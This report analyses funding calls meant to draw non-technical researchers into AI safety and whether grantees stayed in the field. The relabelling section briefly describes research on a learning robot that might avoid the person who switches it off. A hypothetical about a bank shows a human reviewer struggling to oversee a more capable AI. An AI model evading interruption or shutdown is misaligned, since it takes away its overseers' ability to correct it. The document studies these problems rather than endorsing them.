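Few other recent calls aimed at these fields are mainly about safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* comes closest. It invited research proposals, including from early-career applicants, and excluded education and advocacy. The foundation's awards include 373,000 Swedish kronor (roughly $40,000) to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for safety research by international relations specialists on how interactions between AI agents might threaten international security. Another award funds an AI tool to help humanitarian negotiators, which is an application of AI rather than safety research.

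The Future of Life Institute also funds AI safety, but its *2025 grants* include general support for organisations and money for a fellowship that starts people on policy careers in Europe. A political scientist looking for research funding would find little to apply for there.

Coefficient Giving's two other recent calls were about the use and effects of AI. The first was for ways to use AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It closed to applications on 7 February 2026, and 18 days later Coefficient announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The second call is much larger. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), Coefficient expected to spend $10 million to $30 million on global health and wellbeing as AI advances, with a deadline of 21 August 2026. It wanted research and policy work on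 how AI will affect people in poorer countries, including the risks, and not new AI tools for health. This call would suit a development economist far better than any technical call would.

Schmidt Sciences has a humanities programme, which supports both scholars who study AI and those who use it in their research, and a labour programme, which covers AI's effects on work. Universities and public bodies run smaller schemes. RAI UK (2026) divided almost £200,000 among 11 projects on the responsible use of AI, an average of about £18,000 each. TORCH's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance* invited historians, artists, linguists and others to examine how digital technology affects labour and institutions.

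Social scientists, lawyers and humanities scholars can choose from several funders if they want to study AI's effects on society. But since Coefficient closed its governance call, few separate calls have invited them to study how people could keep control of very capable AI systems.

### The case for and against separate calls

One argument for separate calls is that the criteria for judging technical proposals may not suit other fields. Schmidt Sciences tells technical applicants to name their experiments and baselines. A legal scholar asking who should pay for harm done by an AI agent has neither, and a panel of computer scientists may not be able to tell a good legal argument from a bad one. Open Philanthropy's governance staff instead looked for a clear question, a specific audience and consequences for policy, which a good legal paper can offer.

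But a separate call does not guarantee separate reviewers. The UK institute ran the Systemic AI Safety Grants with the public funder for engineering and physical sciences and Innovate UK, which supports business innovation. The chief technology officer of a cybersecurity company chaired the review panel. The institute has not published the reviewers' fields, so many of them may have been social scientists, but engineers and computer scientists did well in the competition.

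Opponents of separate calls argue that questions about human judges, institutions and incentives are part of the technical problem. Funders already pay for work on such questions in technical projects, though specialists in the relevant field don't always lead it. Open Philanthropy's *University of Minnesota — Legal Automation Benchmark* describes a $74,132 grant to measure how well language models do legal tasks, made under a call for tests of AI agents. Dongyeop Kang, a computer scientist, led the project. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* lists $596,200 for a Yale project on how persuasive language models are. Political scientists and psychologists have studied persuasion in people for decades.

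#### A test: supervising a more capable system

Suppose an AI writes changes to a bank's payment software, and a human reviewer must approve each change even though the AI understands the software better than any employee. A psychologist would want to know which flaws the reviewer misses. The answer may change if the bank trains the AI on the reviewer's approvals, so the psychologist has to work with the people training it. A separate call for social scientists would make that harder, so the Alignment Project's section on cognitive science is a better example to follow in this case.

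A sociologist would ask whether bank staff who review changes are free to reject them. If managers praise quick approvals and question every refusal, a reviewer may approve a change despite noticing flaws. To study this, the sociologist would need to interview staff and spend time inside banks, but would not need to train a model. A panel that knows fieldwork would judge such a proposal better than a technical panel, so a separate call makes sense.

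The lawyer's question depends on a number from the psychologist's experiment. Suppose one change in 100 has a flaw, each flaw costs customers £50,000, and a careful check costs the bank £200. The expected harm per change is £500, so a check that catches every flaw is worth doing, and a bank that must pay for all the harm will do it. If the law caps the bank's liability at £10,000 per flaw, the check saves the bank only £100 on average, so the bank will skip it.

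If the AI is so far ahead of the reviewer that a careful check catches only 30 per cent of flaws, the check prevents £150 of harm, which is less than it costs. Even a bank with full liability then has no financial reason to carry it out. The check breaks even at 40 per cent, and below that the choice of legal rule matters more. Under a negligence rule, the bank pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and a court might well find it reasonable to skip a check that costs more than it saves. Customers would then bear the whole loss. Under strict liability, the bank pays however careful it was, so it has a reason to use the AI only where the benefit exceeds £500 per change.

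A lawyer can do this work under a separate grant, provided someone has measured how many flaws reviewers catch and how long they take. A psychologist funded only to improve an oversight method might report whether the new method beats the old one but leave out the reviewers' time. Funders could easily prevent this by requiring technical projects on human oversight to publish both the number of flaws caught and the time spent.

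Singapore tried a closer link in AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025), which offered joint proposals up to S$900,000 for technical experts and up to S$300,000 for experts in the social sciences, humanities or arts, for up to three years. Because the second amount is reserved, a computer scientist cannot just add a sociologist's name to the proposal and keep all the money. But with a quarter of the maximum funding, the sociologist may have little say over which question the team studies. For the bank, this arrangement would suit the psychologist, who needs the AI's developers every week, more than the lawyer, who needs two figures from them.

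## Whether grantees took up safety research and stayed with it

A grant can change what a researcher works on, pay for useful research, or start a lasting interest in AI safety, and it can do any of these without the others. An economist might use the money to prove a valuable theorem they would have proved anyway. Another might switch to AI safety permanently but never produce useful results. To judge a funding call, a funder therefore needs to know what its grantees would have done without the money, whether anyone used their results, and what they worked on after the money ran out.

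Funders have published little about whether grantees took up safety research and stayed with it. The fullest account is Open Philanthropy's April 2017 review of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call, published about a year and a half after the projects began.

### Open Philanthropy's verdict on the 2015 awards

Open Philanthropy contributed to the call mainly to help AI safety grow as a field, and acknowledged that this made success hard to assess. It cited 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops as a rough guide to how much the call had exposed researchers to ideas about safety.

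Both figures came from the Future of Life Institute. The 87 workshops include every one that a grantee organised or took part in. The grants funded 15 workshops and five academic courses, according to the institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). The 43 papers are slightly more than one per project, and some of the research was probably under way before the money arrived. For example, the institute's list includes two 2015 papers by Owain Evans's team on learning the preferences of people who act inconsistently, but most projects were not due to start until that September.

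The number of workshops is also a poor measure of their effect on the people who came. Wendell Wallach of Yale received $180,000 for a series of meetings between specialists from different fields. Some of those invited to the second meeting had never considered how to build trustworthy AI, and the organisers hoped they would adopt it "as a serious research agenda", according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. If one of them took up the work, that might matter more than a dozen talks by people already in the field.

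Open Philanthropy's staff also gave their impressions of the 37 projects, without naming most of them. Eight of the grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the call |
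| 8 | Led by effective altruists, who were somewhat likely to do similar work anyway |
| 6 | On policy and strategy: some would probably have happened anyway, and Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded them |
| 2 | A nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills and its summer school: likely to be valuable |

If these groups don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 projects and leave eight without a verdict. Open Philanthropy thought well of 13 projects, about a third of the total, as research or field-building. For at least some of another 14, it doubted whether the call had made a difference.

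Several of the six policy and strategy projects were probably by researchers from outside computer science, so the people such calls are meant to attract may have received the least favourable verdict. But that verdict may reflect Open Philanthropy's priorities in 2017 as much as the quality of the projects. Seven years later, Open Philanthropy opened a large call for this kind of work.

Open Philanthropy looked more closely at the eight or so projects its money had probably made possible. After reading their first-year reports, its staff judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is mildly encouraging for a funder that wonders whether extra money would only buy weaker projects. However, the grantees wrote the reports, and a project can go as planned without helping anyone.

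The review also covered less direct effects. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, used grant money to run a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2016, and the staff thought the workshop had helped build the field. They suspected a link between the call and a US military research programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no specific evidence. They also thought that journalists had begun to describe AI risk more accurately, but did not know how much the call had contributed.

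Howie Lempel, who had been Open Philanthropy's main contact for the call, concluded that its benefits were worth the money but was less sure that they were worth the considerable staff time.

These verdicts deserve some trust because they include criticism that a funder did not have to publish. But Open Philanthropy was reviewing a call it had paid for, and it relied on the opinions of Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the call. Staff at the Future of Life Institute read the review before publication. Dewey had "relatively low confidence" in the ratings because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. The review does not identify the projects, so others cannot check the ratings against what the researchers did next.

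Eighteen months was also too soon to tell whether grantees would stay in safety research. Most projects were still due grant money, so a grantee working on safety in April 2017 was only doing what the grant required. In 2015, Open Philanthropy planned to track publications and conference talks, but warned that it did not expect to be able to say confidently how successful the projects were. Its page on the 2022 awards lists recipients but no results.

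### Relabelling

Relabelling means using the funder's terms to describe work one would have done anyway, to win the grant. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers carry on as before. It did not estimate how many of the 37 projects fit this description.

A researcher who openly continues earlier work is not relabelling it. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University had built KeYmaera, a tool for proving that computer-controlled machines behave safely, and had used it on a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. In the project summary published by the Future of Life Institute, he proposed extending KeYmaera to machines with AI in them, so the funder knew it was paying for the next stage of an existing programme.

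Other cases are harder to judge from a paper alone. Stuart Russell's project was about how an AI should learn what people want and divide its time between thinking and acting. One resulting paper, by Aijun Bai and Russell, describes a method for grouping similar situations so that a program can plan further ahead. This fits the project, since a planner that wastes less effort makes better use of limited time. But the method also makes AI more capable, and the call was for research on making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable.

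A paper by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, which the institute lists under Nick Bostrom's grant, is much easier to classify. They studied how to keep a learning system from taking human interruptions into account in its decisions. Otherwise, a robot rewarded for moving boxes might learn to avoid the person who sometimes switches it off. Few researchers would study this problem unless they were worried about losing control of an AI.

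This contrast suggests a test for relabelling. A funder could remove the introductions from a grantee's papers, mix the papers with ones from before the grant, and ask specialists which address a safety problem. If they couldn't tell the two groups apart, the grant probably changed the researcher's vocabulary more than the research. The test would sometimes be unfair, because research can help with safety without changing direction. For example, a statistician's method for predicting floods might work on AI failures with few changes.

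*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European Union health research programmes with those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using project descriptions and the resulting publications. Strategic funding clearly changed which projects the funders supported, but it had a more moderate effect on publications. This pattern would appear if researchers relabelled existing work, or if they tried sincerely to change direction but ran into practical limits, which is the study's explanation.

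### How much it costs to move a scientist

The best evidence on whether money changes what scientists study comes from biomedicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined calls in which NIH set aside money for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. A typical call offered $2 million to $3 million in total.

Myers first needed to separate the effect of winning a grant from the fact that winners may be better scientists, and NIH's rules helped. Reviewers score an application alongside others in the same branch of science, but each NIH institute has its own budget, so the application competes for money with others on the same disease. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of funding if one goes to an institute with less money that year. Myers compared applications using groups defined by disease, branch of science and year.

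*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that scientists who won NIH grants published more than applicants of similar quality who lost, and wrote papers closer to the topic NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers also estimated how much money it takes to persuade scientists to change research direction. The estimate uses the money on offer in each call, how closely the topic matched each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. If scientists apply to calls on distant topics only when the sum is large, their applications can be used to infer how much money they want in return for switching. The model also accounts for competition, since scientists may avoid a call that is likely to attract strong rivals.

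Scientists would need to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent, a common amount in the data, and that is far more than NIH pays under any of its common grant types. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the result differently: a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

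Scientists cared much more about a funding call's topic than about the money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) compares scientists by how similar their earlier work was to a call. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Targeted calls may still be worth their cost. Myers found that the scientists who pursued them were more productive, and that this might more than offset the expense of changing direction.

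#### What carries over to AI safety

Myers's $4 million estimate does not apply directly to an economist or a complexity theorist. A biomedical scientist who changes topic may need new equipment, new animals and staff with different training, while a theorist mostly needs time to read. But a psychologist who has to build a machine learning group from scratch may face costs closer to those of a biomedical laboratory. Only the largest awards from Schmidt and Open Philanthropy come near that amount.

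The importance of similarity probably carries over better to AI safety, because specialists in any field have invested years in what they know. If so, a funder can attract more outside researchers by finding questions close to their existing work than by making awards somewhat larger. The UK AI Security Institute found such a question when it recast untrustworthy AI advice as a problem of persuasion, which economists already study.

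Similarity to earlier work also makes relabelling more likely. A call most attracts researchers who need to change their work least, and some need not change it at all. A funder that rejected every proposal that resembled the applicant's earlier papers would lose the specialists it wanted. It would do better to ask applicants what new problem their methods will solve.

The effects of AI safety grants may or may not fade as quickly. A biomedical scientist can usually go back to an old topic that still has funding. An economist who has learned about AI may find that students, journals and employers want more AI work each year, which would make staying easier. But the same demand might have drawn the economist to AI without a grant.

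Myers noted that hardly any money from major funders is meant to help scientists change direction, since grants almost always pay for producing research. A philanthropy could pay an economist to spend a year reading and visiting a machine learning group, without requiring a paper. Such a grant would make it easier to change fields, though the funder would have to accept that some recipients would decide not to switch.

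### Eight outside researchers after their grants

Persistence means continuing to do AI safety research after the grant ends. It has at least three levels: publishing another safety paper, winning another safety grant, and making safety one's main line of work. A researcher can reach one level without the others. An economist with a permanent post might publish on safety for years without needing another grant, while someone else might win a second grant but work mostly on another subject.

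The table below covers seven researchers from the 2015 list who trained in philosophy or the social and behavioural sciences, and Gabriel Recchia, the one clear outsider among Open Philanthropy's 2022 recipients. It is not a complete list of outside researchers. It relies on well-known publications and posts, so some of these researchers may have done more than it shows. The 2015 grants lasted up to three years, so the table includes only work from 2019 onwards for that group.

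| Researcher | Field | Known work on AI risks before the grant | Later safety publication | Safety as main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owain Evans | Philosophy | Yes | Yes: whether models repeat common falsehoods | Yes |
| Seth Baum | Geography | Yes | Yes: a survey of projects to build very general AI | Partly, alongside other catastrophic risks |
| Peter Asaro | Philosophy | Yes, on autonomous weapons | Yes, on the same subject | Partly, alongside other ethics of technology |
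| Heather Roff | Political science | Yes, on autonomous weapons | Yes: the ethics of AI that maximises rewards | Partly, alongside military ethics |
| Long Ouyang | Psychology | None | Yes: training models with human feedback | Depends on how one counts work at OpenAI |
| Seth Herd | Cognitive neuroscience | None | Yes: essays on aligning AI agents | Yes, but only from about 2023 |
| Michael Webb | Economics | None | None | No |
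| Gabriel Recchia | Cognitive science | None | Yes: finding flaws in AI reasoning | Yes |

Seven of the eight published on safety again, if safety includes autonomous weapons. Four of the seven had worked on AI risks before their grants, so the grants could support work they already cared about but not bring them into the field. Asaro, for instance, had helped found a campaign group on robot weapons in 2009.

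The other four grantees are more informative about whether grants attract newcomers to safety, and three of them later published on it. Four grantees are too few to estimate a rate. People who became known for safety research are also easier to trace than those who returned to their old subject, so a complete list would probably show a smaller share publishing on safety.

Herd's case shows that whether a grantee seems to have stayed in safety research can depend on when someone checks. The 2015 grant paid for research on whether an AI with a motivational system like the brain's would keep the goals people gave it. Herd then spent several more years mainly on neuroscience before turning to alignment full time. Someone checking in 2020 would have thought Herd had left the field. The grant may have started Herd's interest in alignment, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also led many people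 to work on AI safety.

Whether Webb stayed with safety research depends on how the term is defined. The 2015 project was about tax and subsidy policy as machines take over more work, which the call explicitly invited. Webb went on to use the text of patents to study which jobs AI is likely to affect. That work continued the subject the funder had paid for, but it doesn't count as safety research if the term covers only preventing harm from AI systems.

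Grants can also keep existing projects going, which none of these measures captures well. Katja Grace was already running AI Impacts, a small project on when AI might match human abilities. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute and $8,700 from an Oxford research centre would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. The grant didn't change Grace's subject, but the project might have closed without it. AI Impacts later became known for its surveys of AI researchers.

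### Second grants and machine learning researchers

Of the eight, only Evans won again when the Future of Life Institute ran a second round in 2018. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten awards. Evans received $225,000 to study how to extend human thinking so that people could oversee more capable AI. The only other 2015 winner to receive a second award was Stefano Ermon, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, who received $100,000.

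The return rate of two in 37 is about what would be expected if all the earlier grantees had applied to the second round and done as well as everyone else. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for a total of $47 million, and the institute awarded $2 million. The second round also concentrated on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, so researchers studying weapons or employment had less reason to apply.

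Ermon won a second safety grant without making safety a main line of work. One of Ermon's first papers under the 2015 grant continued earlier research on estimating probabilities with mathematical guarantees. The 2018 project, on how several AIs could learn what people value, was much closer to alignment, but Ermon is best known for work on models that generate images.

The computer scientist Michael Wellman appears on both the 2015 and 2022 lists. Wellman's 2015 project was about whether automated traders could destabilise financial markets. According to the institute's archive, Wellman and Uday Rajan gave a talk on AI threats to the financial system on 4 June 2015, before the review panel had chosen the winners. The award therefore cannot have prompted Wellman's interest, but the call might have, since it opened in January and full proposals were due in May.

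David Bau of Northeastern University, who studies what happens inside neural networks, is the clearest case of a machine learning grantee who stayed in safety research. After Bau's April 2022 award, Open Philanthropy gave a further $562,128 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* records another $1,095,017 over two years. Including a small grant for a postdoctoral position, the later awards total about $1.73 million.

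Bau had been publishing on the subject for years before 2022, so these grants expanded an existing programme. NSF later awarded Northeastern $9 million for a project, led by Bau, to give US researchers access to the internal workings of large models. Bau would therefore probably have continued in some form without Open Philanthropy. Its grants may also have helped Bau's group win the NSF award, by paying for the results and staff that made the proposal convincing.

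Outside researchers have fewer funders to turn to for a second grant. An economist who returns to studying auctions after the first grant may have lacked funding rather than interest. A fair comparison would count how many of the people who wanted to continue found funding.

Outside researchers can also enter the field by taking a post in a machine learning laboratory, as happened with the small grant to Bau's laboratory. Good Ventures' *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* reports that the $72,062 paid for a post for Sam Marks, who had trained as a mathematician and went on to work on AI safety at Anthropic. Counting only principal investigators would miss his change of career, because the grant would be listed under a machine learning professor.

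Junior researchers may switch fields more readily than professors, since they have spent less time on their old subject and have more years left to work on a new one. Funders could check this by recording the field of each student and postdoctoral researcher on a grant and asking later what they work on. For a call like the 2015 one, with 37 projects, that might mean following up 50 to 100 people, which one assistant could do in a few weeks.

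### Grantees who move to AI companies

Several grantees work or have worked for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Paul Christiano, who won a grant in 2015, worked on training AI from human feedback at OpenAI, then left to found a safety nonprofit. Ouyang also joined OpenAI. From the 2022 list, Samuel Bowman and Monte MacDiarmid work on alignment at Anthropic, and Roger Grosse has worked there while remaining a professor in Toronto.

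A grantee who moves to an AI company may still be doing safety research. Someone who studies deception in language models at Anthropic is, possibly with better access to models than any university could offer. Because they no longer need grants, a measure based on further grants would wrongly count this full-time safety researcher as having dropped out.

It is sensible to classify people by what they work on, because counting everyone at an AI company as a safety researcher would be just as misleading. Some work is still hard to classify. In 2022 Ouyang was the first author of OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. The training made the model's answers more truthful and less offensive, which is progress on alignment. It also made the model far more useful, and OpenAI built ChatGPT with similar methods.

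Funders should report grantees' moves to companies separately, because whether a move counts as a success depends on the purpose of the call. A move from a university to a company's alignment team is a success if the funder mainly wants more people to work on safety, but a setback if it wants research that does not depend on the companies, since the researcher's employer can now decide what to study and publish. For a funder that wants both, publishing the two numbers would be more useful than counting each move as half a success.

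### Why later work does not prove that a grant mattered

Selection panels try to choose people who will do good safety work, and such people are more likely than others to continue with or without a grant. Suppose ten economists win grants and six are publishing on safety five years later. If four of ten similar economists who narrowly missed out are also publishing on safety, the grants account for about two of the six.

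Funders can easily misjudge whether their grants led researchers to take up safety work and stay with it, because they see their successes more often than their failures. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 call that it had seen many researchers switch into safety. Its staff would come across those who switched and stayed, at conferences and in new applications. They would be less likely to hear from someone who spent two years on safety and went back to linguistics, or from someone who switched into safety with another funder's support or with none.

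Some projects would also have found money elsewhere. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought this fairly likely for some of the institute's winners but doubted it was true of most. It didn't consider this a major concern, because it also wanted the call as a whole to succeed and didn't want talented applicants to lose interest after a rejection. Those are reasonable goals, but they make the effect of any single grant even harder to identify.

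The most practical remedy is to follow rejected applicants as well as winners. The Alignment Project has 41 unsuccessful finalists to compare with its 60 winners. Suppose that in 2031 half of the winners and 30 per cent of the unsuccessful finalists are still publishing on safety. The difference would be 20 percentage points, but because the groups are small, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 19 points either way. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 40 points.

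The institute could narrow that range by combining its results with those of other funders, such as Schmidt Sciences. It could also compare the lowest-scoring grantees with the highest-scoring rejected applicants, who should be closest in quality, but this would make the groups even smaller. A lottery among proposals of similar quality would give the cleanest comparison. The institute kept that option open in its Systemic AI Safety Grants.

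None of this would show whether the research helped. A grantee might spend 20 years on a method no developer adopts, or solve one useful problem and leave. Usefulness takes even longer to judge than persistence because it depends on how AI develops. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it too early to say which lines of research would matter for advanced systems, and its caution was justified. Few of the winning projects dealt with deep learning, which came to dominate AI. Christiano's project studied how an AI could do what a person would have chosen if consulted. The project did not depend on a particular technology, and its question became more practical once models could learn from human feedback.

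### The awards of 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent grants have not ended, so it is too early to tell whether their recipients will stay in safety research. The mechanism design paper by Bergemann and colleagues shows that leading economists will work on alignment when a funder pays for it, but not whether they will continue once the funding ends. Schmidt's 2026 awards can last three years, so some of those projects will run until at least 2029.

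If the effect of AI safety grants fades as that of NIH's grants did, a survey in 2028 would find most grantees still interested and give too favourable a picture. 2030 or 2031 would be a better time to survey the Alignment Project's grantees. The 2022 recipients are just reaching the same stage after their awards, so Coefficient Giving could survey all 24 of them now.

Funders could get an early sign of whether grantees will stay with safety research by watching for choices that a grant does not require. An economist who adds AI safety to a graduate course, or takes on a doctoral student to work on it, has made a commitment that will outlast a two-year award. A second paper on a question the proposal did not mention would be another good sign.

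Judging whether grantees took up safety research also requires a record of where they started, which is hard to reconstruct years later. Before a project begins, a funder could ask every applicant, including those it doesn't fund, what share of their research time went to AI safety in the past year and what they will work on if they are turned down. This would add two lines to the application form.
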